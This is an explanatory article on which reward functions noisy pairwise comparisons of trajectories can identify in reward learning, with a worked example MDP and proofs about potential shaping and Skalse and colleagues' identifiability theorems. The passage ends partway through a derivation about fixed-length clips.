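# What noisy comparisons of trajectories reveal about a reward function

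## What is being compared, and when do two reward functions count as equivalent?

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer a reward function from human judgement or behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a system's behaviour, and a training algorithm then looks for behaviour with a high total. Engineers use these methods for tasks such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, where people can easily recognise a good performance but struggle to write a formula for it.

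Reward functions are often learned from pairwise comparisons. A person watches two short recordings of the system and picks the better one, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that accounts for the choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

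Comparisons cannot always determine the reward function, because two functions can imply the same answer to every question. Economists call an unknown quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of values. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the intuition that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing, so an observer can often explain their behaviour in more than one way. Working out which reward functions remain in the set requires a precise description of the behaviour and a precise model of how the person chooses, including their mistakes.

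### Decision processes and returns

Behaviour is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment. The process has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a), regardless of what happened earlier. A separate distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition (s, a, s′), and a discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

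Many authors write the reward as R(s, a), so an action taken in a given state gets the same reward wherever it leads. With R(s, a, s′), the reward can also depend on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses R(s, a, s′) because some ambiguity is visible only in this form, and the definitions below follow that paper.

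A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A fragment is a finite stretch of such a sequence; it may begin in any state, and it may even consist of one state and no action at all. The return G is the discounted sum of rewards. For a fragment ζ of n steps,

G(ζ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ),

and for a trajectory the sum simply continues. Tasks that end fit the same formalism by way of terminal states, which lead only back to themselves and pay 0 for ever after.

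A transition is possible if τ gives it a probability above zero. It is reachable if it also lies on some possible trajectory from a starting state. If no starting state leads to a particular state, the transitions out of that state may be possible, but they never occur when the process begins at a starting state.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return over the starting states and the environment's randomness. The policy order ranks all policies by J, with optimal policies at the top. The value V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s onwards, Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a, and the advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). A star marks the versions for an optimal policy, so A⋆(s, a) is zero for the best actions in s and negative for the rest. Researchers who learn from demonstrations often assume a Boltzmann-rational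 policy, which picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βA⋆(s, a)). The worse an action is, the less often such a demonstrator takes it.

### A small example

The example used throughout is a process with two starting states, A and B, and discount factor γ = 0.9. State A has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the end, a terminal state. "Gamble" leads with equal probability to state W, which gives a reward of 4 on entry, or to state L, which gives 0. The only move from W or L leads to the end and gives 0. State B has a single action, which gives 1 and leads to the end. There are four possible trajectories.

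| Trajectory | Course | Return |
|---|---|---|
| safe | A, then the end | 1 |
| W | A, then W, then the end | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 |
| L | A, then L, then the end | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| B | B, then the end | 1 |

Gambling has an expected return of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, compared with 1 for playing safe, so an optimal policy gambles at A. The advantage of "safe" is therefore −1. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 gambles with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.731.

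### The noisy evaluator

Suppose now that a person, the evaluator, looks at two trajectories and names the better one. An evaluator who never erred would always name the one with the higher return. In a Boltzmann comparison the evaluator errs, and errs more often when the returns are close:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(βG(ξ₁)) / [exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))] = σ(β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how sharply the choices respond to a difference in return. Near β = 0 the evaluator might as well toss a coin, and at a very large β mistakes almost vanish.

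In the example, the W trajectory returns 3 more than the safe one, so with β = 1 the evaluator prefers W with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.953. The L trajectory returns 1 less than the safe one, so the evaluator prefers L with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. The safe and B trajectories both return 1, so the evaluator chooses each with probability 0.5. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equal β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)), so anyone who knows β and the exact probability can calculate the exact difference in return.

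According to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the formula, in 1929, for chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley had come to the subject through taste tests, which have no natural scale of measurement and in which judges cope better with two samples at a time than with many. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a positive worth wᵢ and puts the probability of choosing i over j at wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). Setting the worth of a trajectory to exp(βG) turns this into the Boltzmann comparison. In the example, the worths are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for W and e ≈ 2.72 for safe, so the probability of choosing W is again 54.6/(54.6 + 2.72) ≈ 0.953.

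Bradley points out that multiplying every worth by the same constant changes none of the probabilities, and the usual remedy is to scale the worths to sum to 1. Multiplying the worths by a constant is equivalent to adding a fixed amount to every return. Comparisons can therefore reveal the difference between two trajectories' returns, but not either return's absolute value.

Bradley reports that the model usually fits people's choices in food and consumer testing, and that where it fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack. In one set of data he reanalyses, judges made 372 comparisons among four variations of a product. The fitted worths predict that the second variation beats the first in about 116 of their 140 comparisons; it won 112, and a formal test gave no reason to doubt the model. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry use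 the logistic, and Bradley finds that the two give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects arguments that lead to the logistic version and adds a new one, that under plausible constraints it is the simplest model of pairwise comparison by an explicit measure of simplicity.

Christiano and colleagues applied the model to the behaviour of learning agents. Their evaluators, contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and usually answered within three to five seconds. The researchers used a neural network to assign a reward to each observation and action, replaced G with the sum of those rewards over a clip, and trained the network so that the formula fitted the recorded choices. Their method differs from the definitions above in three ways. The sums have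 no discount. The clips generally begin in different states, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the environment at will. They also assumed that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, since people keep making some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. In the example, this assumption would lower the probability of preferring W to safe from 0.953 to 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.05 ≈ 0.907.

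The same basic formula is still in use. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars, with annotators judging which of two drives was more ethically appropriate. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives it as the model behind preference-based learning. Both omit β, which amounts to setting β = 1.

### Equivalence and ambiguity

As the evaluator answers the same question more times, the share of answers favouring one trajectory approaches the probability of choosing it. Unlimited data therefore determine the choice probability for every pair, which gives six probabilities for the four trajectories in the example. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to everything that unlimited data could be used to learn about R. For demonstrations, f(R) would be a policy, and for comparisons it is the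 list of choice probabilities.

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for the data source f when f(R₁) = f(R₂). All the functions equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. No learning algorithm can distinguish between members of a class using data from f alone. Given unlimited data, a method that fits predicted probabilities to recorded choices does equally well with any member of the true function's class, and the member it learns depends on the details of the method. Christiano and colleagues compared pairs of clips with the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changed both clips' total rewards by the same amount and left the predictions unchanged. Because the data did not determine this constant, they shifted the learned rewards to have an average of zero.

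The same idea allows a comparison between data sources. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g, written f ≤ g, if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

If we can calculate g's data from f's, then any two reward functions that produce the same data for f also produce the same data for g, so f carries at least as much information about the reward as g.

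The choice probabilities of the noisy evaluator in the example determine how an evaluator who never errs would answer, because the better trajectory is the one preferred with probability above one half. But different probabilities can correspond to the same perfect answers. If the reward for entering W rises from 4 to 5, the perfect evaluator still ranks W first, safe and B tied, and L last, while the probability that the noisy evaluator prefers W to safe rises from 0.953 to σ(4) ≈ 0.982. Unlimited noisy answers therefore distinguish two reward functions that unlimited perfect answers do not. The 10% of random answers in Christiano's version lose no information when the number of answers is unlimited and the rate is known. Subtracting 0.05 from the observed probability and dividing by 0.9 recovers the original probability, so data with and without the random answers are equally ambiguous.

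Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way, because each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

The definition covers uses of the learned reward as well as data, because a use is also something computed from the reward. If h(R) is the set of optimal policies for R, then f ≤ h means that all reward functions consistent with the data have the same optimal policies. The remaining ambiguity then doesn't matter if one only wants an optimal policy and the environment stays the same.

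Skalse and colleagues describe their paper, released in 2022 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, as the first formal account of this ambiguity for trajectory preferences. Earlier work had partly covered learning from demonstrations. For comparisons of full trajectories from the starting states, Skalse and colleagues find that two reward functions are equivalent if and only if one can be turned into the other by a restricted kind of potential shaping, changes to rewards on unreachable transitions, or both.

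This account idealises by assuming that data are unlimited and that the evaluator follows the formula. To tell a probability of 0.953 from one of 0.982, an experimenter would have to repeat the same question about two hundred times before the standard error fell to half the gap, whereas Christiano's contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a whole task. Comparisons can therefore at best identify the equivalence class, and real data sets fall short of that. Skalse regards some error in any such model of the evaluator as unavoidable, and this error can lead to a wrong reward function even when the data are plentiful.

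### Ways of changing a reward function

We can describe an equivalence class by listing the changes to a reward function that keep it in the class. Below, R₁ is the original reward and R₂ is the changed one.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every transition the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = 0 at terminal states.

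If W has a potential of 2 in the example and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for entering W rises from 4 to 5.8, and the reward for leaving it falls from 0 to −2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method to give learning agents extra guidance. They proved that it never changes which policies are optimal in any environment, and that no other added reward has this guarantee without some knowledge of the environment. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move between two points in a conservative force field depends on the points and not on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this resemblance into a formal theory in which the shaping term is the gradient of the potential.

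The shaping is k-initial if the potential has the same value at every state where the process can start:

Φ(s) = k for every starting state s.

In the example, this condition requires Φ(A) = Φ(B) but does not constrain the potentials of W and L. Setting Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 0 would still give potential shaping, but it would not be k-initial.

Successor-state redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action and keeps the action's expected reward fixed:

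E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a, with s′ distributed according to τ(· | s, a).

One such change lowers the reward for entering W from 4 to 3 and raises the reward for entering L from 0 to 1, since gambling still yields 2 on average. With unequal odds the two amounts would differ. If W had a chance of one quarter, lowering its reward by 3 would be offset by raising L's by 1. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution and point out that it is impossible when the reward depends only on the state and the action.

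A mask lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set X of transitions and leaves it alone everywhere else:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) for every transition outside X.

Here X will usually contain transitions that can never appear in the data. For instance, "safe" never leads from A to W, so the value of R(A, safe, W) has no effect on anything that happens. Masking impossible transitions like this one is also a case of successor-state redistribution, because an outcome of probability zero adds nothing to an expected reward. Masking a transition that is possible but unreachable is not, because changing its reward changes the expected reward of an action in a state that the process never visits.

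Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′), with c > 0.

Doubling the rewards in the example doubles every return but doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. With β fixed, it raises the noisy evaluator's probability of preferring W to safe from σ(3) to σ(6). If β is unknown, it could be half as large, which would keep the probability at σ(3).

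The widest class that matters for choosing a policy contains every change that keeps the best actions best. Skalse and colleagues call such a change optimality-preserving, and they define it by the existence of a function Ψ on the states with

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

where the two sides are equal exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. The function Ψ plays the part of the optimal value function for the new reward. Potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and positive scaling all belong to this class, and so do far cruder changes. Raising the reward for entering W from 4 to 100 qualifies, because gambling was already the best action at A.

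## Which reward changes leave every comparison of full trajectories unchanged?

Suppose the evaluator compares every pair of trajectories that the process can produce from its starting states, and we know β and all the choice probabilities exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.9 that this information determines the reward function up to k-initial potential shaping, for any number k, and a mask of the unreachable transitions. Only these changes, alone or combined, leave every choice probability the same.

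The proof first establishes what the comparison probabilities imply about the returns, and then which reward functions are compatible with those returns. Researchers have since taken a similar approach to other kinds of feedback. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which sorts comparisons into four classes, starts with the set of rewards that produce the same distribution of answers and then examines what can still be guaranteed when using a reward from that set.

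### From probabilities to returns

As before, the log-odds give the difference in return:

G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of preferring ξ₁ to ξ₂.

Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one gap in return because the slope of the logistic function, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), is positive everywhere. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves this as a lemma for a model in which each evaluator has a trust parameter in place of β. The lemma covers every value of the parameter except zero, at which the evaluator picks either trajectory with equal probability. An evaluator with a negative value tends to pick the worse trajectory, but the probability still determines the gap because it falls steadily as the gap grows.

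The step would also work with Thurstone's normal curve, which rises everywhere too. It would fail for an evaluator who picked the worse trajectory exactly 10% of the time regardless of the gap in return, so that they preferred W to safe with probability 0.9 whether W's return was 3 higher or 300 higher.

Now choose one trajectory as a reference and compare all the others with it. In the example, with β = 1 and the safe trajectory as the reference, the evaluator prefers W, L and B to safe with probabilities 0.953, 0.269 and 0.5. The differences in return are therefore 3, −1 and 0. If g is the unknown return of the safe trajectory, the four returns are

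safe: g, W: g + 3, L: g − 1, B: g.

The other three comparisons add no information about the reward function. The gap between W and L has to be 3 − (−1) = 4, so the evaluator must prefer W to L with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.982. If the observed share settled at 0.9 instead, no reward function would fit the data, which would mean the evaluator does not follow the model. The true value of g is 1, but every probability would be the same if g were −50.

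Bradley's worths are also determined only up to this constant, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes the same for learning from preferences. The constant applies to the returns. The rewards of single transitions are more ambiguous, because many different sets of rewards add up to the same returns.

In principle, finitely many comparisons are enough to determine every difference in return, even though most processes have infinitely many trajectories. Every return is a weighted sum of the same finite list of rewards, so only finitely many differences in return can be linearly independent, and the rest can be calculated from those.

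A single reference trajectory is convenient for the proof but often a bad choice for an experiment. If ξ₁ has a return 10 higher than the reference and β = 1, the evaluator picks the reference about once in 22,000 answers. After 1,000 answers, an experimenter will most likely have seen only votes for ξ₁, and the formula then gives an infinite gap. A third trajectory with a return halfway between the two splits the gap into two gaps of 5. For each of these, 1,000 answers would include about seven votes for the trajectory with the lower return, which is enough for a rough estimate. Adding the two estimates gives an estimate of the full gap.

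### What shaping does to a return

The remaining question is which reward functions have the same returns as R₁ up to one common constant. Lemma B.3 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues answers it:

Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns under reward functions R₁ and R₂, and let k be a constant. Then G₂(ξ) = G₁(ξ) − k for every possible trajectory ξ from a starting state if and only if R₂ can be obtained from R₁ by k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions.

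The easy direction is that shaping shifts the returns. Over a fragment of n steps, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and only its two ends survive:

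G₂(ζ) = G₁(ζ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

A full trajectory never stops, so n grows without limit. With finitely many states Φ has a largest and a smallest value, and since γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. That leaves

G₂(ξ) = G₁(ξ) − Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state, whatever happens afterwards. If Φ(s₀) = k at every starting state, every return falls by k and the differences between returns stay the same. The mask doesn't change returns either, because no trajectory from a starting state contains an unreachable transition.

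For the example, take Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 2, Φ(W) = 1 and Φ(L) = −1, with zero at the end.

| Transition | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe, end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| A, gamble, W | 4 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 2.9 |
| A, gamble, L | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) − 2 = −2.9 | −2.9 |
| W to the end | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| L to the end | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| B to the end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

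All six rewards have changed, and every return has fallen by 2. The W trajectory returns 2.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 2 instead of 4, the L trajectory returns −2.9 + 0.9 × 1 = −2 instead of 0, and the safe and B trajectories return −1 instead of 1. W's return is still 3 higher than safe's, so the evaluator still prefers W with probability 0.953, and the other five probabilities are also unchanged.

Reading the new rewards one at a time could easily mislead someone. Leaving L now earns 1, the second-highest reward in the table, although nothing about that move was good under the old rewards. The 1 only offsets part of the 2.9 that the agent lost when it entered L.

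The finite set of states matters here. Jenner and colleagues point out that with infinitely many states a potential can grow without bound, and then the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) need not vanish. For example, suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line of states that extends forever in both directions, and can only move further out. Each step to the right earns 1 and each step to the left earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory to the right returns 10 and the one to the left returns 0. These rewards have the form of a shaping term, with Φ(0) = 0, Φ(1) ≈ 1.11, Φ(2) ≈ 2.35 and so on to the right, and Φ = 0 everywhere to the left. On the right, Φ grows fast enough to offset the discount, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 10 instead of 0. Adding this shaping term to a reward function would therefore change how the two trajectories compare, although both start from the same state.

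### Why no other change works

For the harder direction, we assume only that every trajectory from a starting state returns k less under R₂ than under R₁. We have to find a potential that accounts for this difference.

Take any reachable state s. Because s is reachable, some fragment ζ leads to it from a starting state, in n steps, say. Let ξ be any possible trajectory that continues from s. Joining the two gives a full trajectory from a starting state, and its return is the return of the first part plus the discounted return of the second:

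G(ζ + ξ) = G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ).

This holds for G₁ and for G₂. Subtract one equation from the other, use the fact that the joined trajectory returns k less under R₂, and solve for the part after s:

G₁(ξ) − G₂(ξ) = [k − G₁(ζ) + G₂(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain ξ, so the difference in return is the same for every continuation from s. The left-hand side does not contain ζ, so the difference is also the same for every route into s. It can depend only on s, so we define Φ(s) to be this difference.

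In the example, we can recover the potential from the two reward functions this way. The route from A to W earned 4 and now earns 2.9, and k is 2, so Φ(W) = (2 − 4 + 2.9)/0.9 = 1. The same calculation for L gives Φ(L) = (2 − 0 − 2.9)/0.9 = −1. Both match the values we started with.

The argument is easier to see when a state has two routes into it. Suppose B has a second action, "detour", which leads to W with a reward of 2. The route through A has already fixed Φ(W) at 1, so under the new reward function the detour must earn 2 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = 0.9. If it earned 1.8 instead, the detour trajectory would return 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, which is 1.1 less than before, while the safe trajectory would return 2 less. The evaluator's probability of preferring the detour to safe would rise from σ(1) ≈ 0.731 to σ(1.9) ≈ 0.870, and this change would be detectable in the comparison data.

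We still have to check that this Φ turns R₁ into R₂. Take a reachable transition (s, a, s′) and let ξ′ be any possible trajectory from s′. The trajectory that begins with this transition and continues with ξ′ returns R₁(s, a, s′) + γG₁(ξ′) under the first reward function and R₂(s, a, s′) + γG₂(ξ′) under the second. By definition, the difference between these two returns is Φ(s), and the difference between G₁(ξ′) and G₂(ξ′) is Φ(s′). Hence

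Φ(s) = R₁(s, a, s′) − R₂(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′),

and rearranging gives R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. For a starting state we can let ζ have no steps at all, and the formula for Φ(s) gives k. From a terminal state both returns are zero, so Φ is zero there. On unreachable transitions the mask covers whatever difference remains, and the lemma follows.

Theorem 3.9 now follows. The probabilities determine all the returns up to a constant, and by the lemma, the rewards compatible with such returns are exactly those that k-initial shaping and the mask can produce, where k can take any value.

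Equivalently, comparisons cannot detect the difference D = R₂ − R₁ when D, treated as a reward function, gives every trajectory the same total. Jenner and colleagues prove the closely related result that a reward function must be a shaping term with a bounded potential if it gives the same return to all infinite trajectories from the same state. They also offer a test that does not require finding the potential. They call two two-step fragments with the same first and last state a diamond. If D is a shaping term, its total is the same along both sides of every diamond. The converse holds if any two transitions out of the same state can meet again one step later.

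The example satisfies this condition, since every move from A can be followed by a move to the end or, if already there, by staying. Under D, the route from A to the end through "safe" totals −2, the route through W totals −1.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2, and the route through L totals −2.9 + 0.9 × 1 = −2. So D is a shaping term, and it is also k-initial because B's only trajectory totals −2 too. If we had instead raised only the reward for entering W from 4 to 5, the change would have totaled 1 on the route through W and 0 on the other two.

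### How much freedom remains

The example has six rewards that matter, one for each row of the table. The comparisons determine three numbers, the gaps between the safe trajectory and the other three, and leave k, Φ(W) and Φ(L) free. In general, when no starting state is terminal, the free numbers are k, one number for each reachable state that is neither starting nor terminal, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. In a large process with few starting states, comparisons of full trajectories therefore leave almost as many numbers free as there are states.

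Skalse shows that potential shaping moves a reward function within a flat subset of the space of all reward functions, like a line or a plane in ordinary space. The average of two members of a class is therefore also a member, and its potential and k are the averages of theirs. An engineer who trained several models on the same unlimited comparisons could average their rewards without worsening the fit.

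The proof does not use transition probabilities. The class of reward changes that leave every comparison unchanged depends only on which transitions are possible and where the process can start, so it would be the same if gambling led to W with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. Successor-state redistribution does depend on transition probabilities, and it is not in this class.

Fewer potentials qualify if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, since the shaping term must then be the same for every possible next state. For gambling, the term would have to be the same whether it led to W or to L, which requires Φ(W) = Φ(L). Skalse and colleagues note that some shaping usually remains possible. If every action has a certain outcome, the restriction rules out no potentials, because the state and action already determine the next state.

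### Starting states and terminal states

The agent gains γΦ(s) on the step into a state s and loses Φ(s) on the step out, and these amounts cancel after discounting. A trajectory begins in its starting state without a step into it, so that state's initial potential is not cancelled and is the only one left in the return.

If two starting states have different potentials, shaping subtracts different amounts from the returns of their trajectories. Take Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 0. The three trajectories from A now return −4, −1 and −5, and the B trajectory still returns 1. The safe and B trajectories used to be tied, but the evaluator now prefers safe with probability σ(−5) ≈ 0.007. The three comparisons among trajectories from A have the same probabilities as before, so only a comparison across starting states can reveal the change.

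The result would be different if the process began in an extra state from which the environment moved to A or B at random, and if we did not know the rewards for those first moves. Those rewards could then offset any difference between the potentials of A and B.

If the process always starts at A, the condition on Φ adds no restriction. Any potential that is zero at the end is then k-initial, with k = Φ(A), so the theorem allows every potential shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described. Similarly, Skalse proves that a reward change shifts the returns of all trajectories from a single state s by the same amount if and only if it is potential shaping, apart from arbitrary changes to transitions unreachable from s. In the example, the B transition would become unreachable too, and a learned reward of 1,000 for it would fit the data as well as a reward of 1.

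Terminal states must still have Φ = 0 when there is only one start state. A terminal state gives reward 0 forever by definition. If its potential were c, shaping would change the reward for staying there to γc − c, which is zero only if c is zero. Giving the end state a nonzero potential can change comparisons even if we keep its own reward at 0. For example, if Φ(end) = 10 and every other potential is 0, each move into the end state gives 9 more reward. The safe trajectory then returns 10 and the W trajectory returns 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1, because W reaches the end a step later and the extra reward is discounted. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2.1, and the probability of preferring W falls from 0.953 to 0.891.

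### Adding a constant to every reward

In a problem that never terminates, one familiar change is a special case of shaping. Adding c to the reward of every step raises every return by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). Skalse writes this as shaping with the same potential everywhere,

Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1),

since γΦ − Φ is then equal to c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 the potential is −10 in every state, and every return rises by 10. All starting states share this potential, so the change is k-initial and comparisons cannot detect it.

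The argument fails when the process can end, because trajectories that end at different times receive the constant for different numbers of steps. Suppose 1 is added to each of the six rewards in the example, but the reward at the end stays 0. The safe and B trajectories now return 2. The W trajectory has two steps before the end, so it returns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, and the L trajectory returns 1.9. The probability that the evaluator prefers L to safe rises from 0.269 to 0.475. This problem doesn't arise with infinite trajectories or the paired clips of Christiano and colleagues, because the trajectories being compared are equally long.

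Unless every trajectory has the same number of steps, adding a small bonus or penalty per step to a task that ends changes what the evaluator would choose, so comparisons of full trajectories determine that bonus or penalty.

### Comparisons against exact scores

One could ask for the exact return of each trajectory instead of asking which of two is better. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.7 that the returns of all possible trajectories from starting states determine the reward function up to shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state and a mask of unreachable transitions. The proof applies Lemma B.3 with k = 0, since equal returns differ by a shift of zero.

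Comparisons therefore reveal everything about the reward that scores do except a single number, however large the process is. This is surprising because a comparison has only two possible answers, while a score can be any number. The result holds only when the noisy comparisons are unlimited. With a limited number, scores would be far more informative, especially about trajectories whose returns are far apart.

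Knowing the return of one trajectory is enough to remove the difference. If the process could start in a terminal state, that trajectory would return 0 by definition, and comparing the others with it would fix k at 0. Otherwise, somebody has to provide a return. In the example, being told that the B trajectory returns exactly 1 would fix g at 1 and so determine all four returns. Φ(W) and Φ(L) would still be free, so we would know that the W trajectory returns 4 in total, but not how much of that the agent earns on entering W and how much on leaving it.

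## How does the answer depend on which pairs are compared?

Theorem 3.9 assumes that the evaluator compares full trajectories and can compare any two, even if they start in different states. Few experiments meet these assumptions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, evaluators watched clips of a second or two, and annotators who help train language models usually compare two answers to the same question. Each selection of pairs determines a different set of return differences, so each leaves a different equivalence class of reward functions. The result depends on whether trajectories can stop partway and whether the two trajectories in a pair can start in different states.

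### Recordings that can stop anywhere

Comparisons of full trajectories cannot separate the reward for entering W from the reward for leaving it, but comparisons that include a recording that stops as soon as the agent enters W can.

Suppose the evaluator compares every possible fragment with every other. An empty fragment, a single state with no action, has a return of 0. Let P be the probability that the evaluator prefers the one-step fragment (s, a, s′) to the empty fragment (s). The return of the one-step fragment is just the reward of that transition, so

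P = σ(βR(s, a, s′)), and therefore R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

One comparison, repeated often enough, gives the reward of one transition exactly. Skalse and colleagues use this formula to prove their Theorem 3.8, that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward function except on impossible transitions, which no possible fragment contains.

In the last section, shaping the example's reward with Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 2, Φ(W) = 1 and Φ(L) = −1 left the probabilities of all six comparisons of full trajectories unchanged. The table gives the probability, at β = 1, that the evaluator prefers each single transition to the empty fragment, before and after shaping.

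| Transition | Original reward | Probability | Shaped reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe, end | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0.269 |
| A, gamble, W | 4 | 0.982 | 2.9 | 0.948 |
| A, gamble, L | 0 | 0.5 | −2.9 | 0.052 |
| W to the end | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.269 |
| L to the end | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| B to the end | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0.269 |

Every probability in the table has changed, so any one of these comparisons would reveal the shaping. In a full trajectory the shaping term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, but a fragment ends before that happens. For the step from A to W the term is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the return changes by 0.9 − Φ(A) = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

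Fragments can also include transitions that are possible but unreachable. Even if the process always started at A, a fragment could begin at B, so the evaluator could judge the B transition like any other.

Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of their theorem to the very flexible comparisons it permits, including comparisons with empty trajectories. The practical objection is that comparing against an empty trajectory requires a clear idea of what counts as zero reward. An empty fragment is a still picture, and the evaluator has to say whether a second of behaviour is better than none.

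The empty fragment turns out to be dispensable. Suppose the evaluator only compares one-step fragments with two-step fragments. Two one-step fragments that meet the same two-step fragment give the difference between their own rewards, so the comparisons determine all rewards up to a common constant c. Adding c to every reward raises the return of a one-step fragment by c and that of a two-step fragment by c + γc. The comparisons can miss this only if

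c + γc = c,

which requires c = 0. In the example, the step from A to W returns 4, and the fragment that goes on from W to the end also returns 4, so the evaluator picks each with probability 0.5. If every one of the six rewards were 1 higher, the returns would be 5 and 5.9, and the evaluator would pick the longer fragment with probability σ(0.9) ≈ 0.711.

The argument assumes that the evaluator adds up rewards. A person comparing a short clip with a long one may well judge the average quality of the behaviour instead. Without a discount, adding c to every reward would then raise both averages by c, so the comparisons could not determine c, however many different lengths the clips had.

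### Clips of one fixed length

Researchers often avoid the problem of unequal lengths by showing clips that all have the same number of steps. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of trajectories or fragments with a minimum or maximum length to future work. For clips of exactly n steps, a short calculation that is not in their paper gives the answer.

Suppose the process never terminates, γ is below 1, and the evaluator compares all possible n-step clips, wherever they begin. The comparisons then fail to distinguish the reward functions R₁ and R₂ exactly when their difference, D = R₂ − R₁, gives every n-step clip the same total, C.

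Take any possible stretch of n + 1 transitions, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. It contains two clips of n steps, which overlap in all but one transition each:

D(x₀) + γD(x₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ₋₁) = C,

D(x₁) + γD(x₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ) = C.

Multiply the lower equation by γ and subtract it from the upper one. The shared transitions cancel and leave

D(x₀) − γⁿD(xₙ) = C(1 − γ).

The same relation connects xₙ with the transition n steps after it, and so on down any continuation. Substituting again and again gives

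D(x₀) = C(1 − γ)(1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + …) = C(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ).

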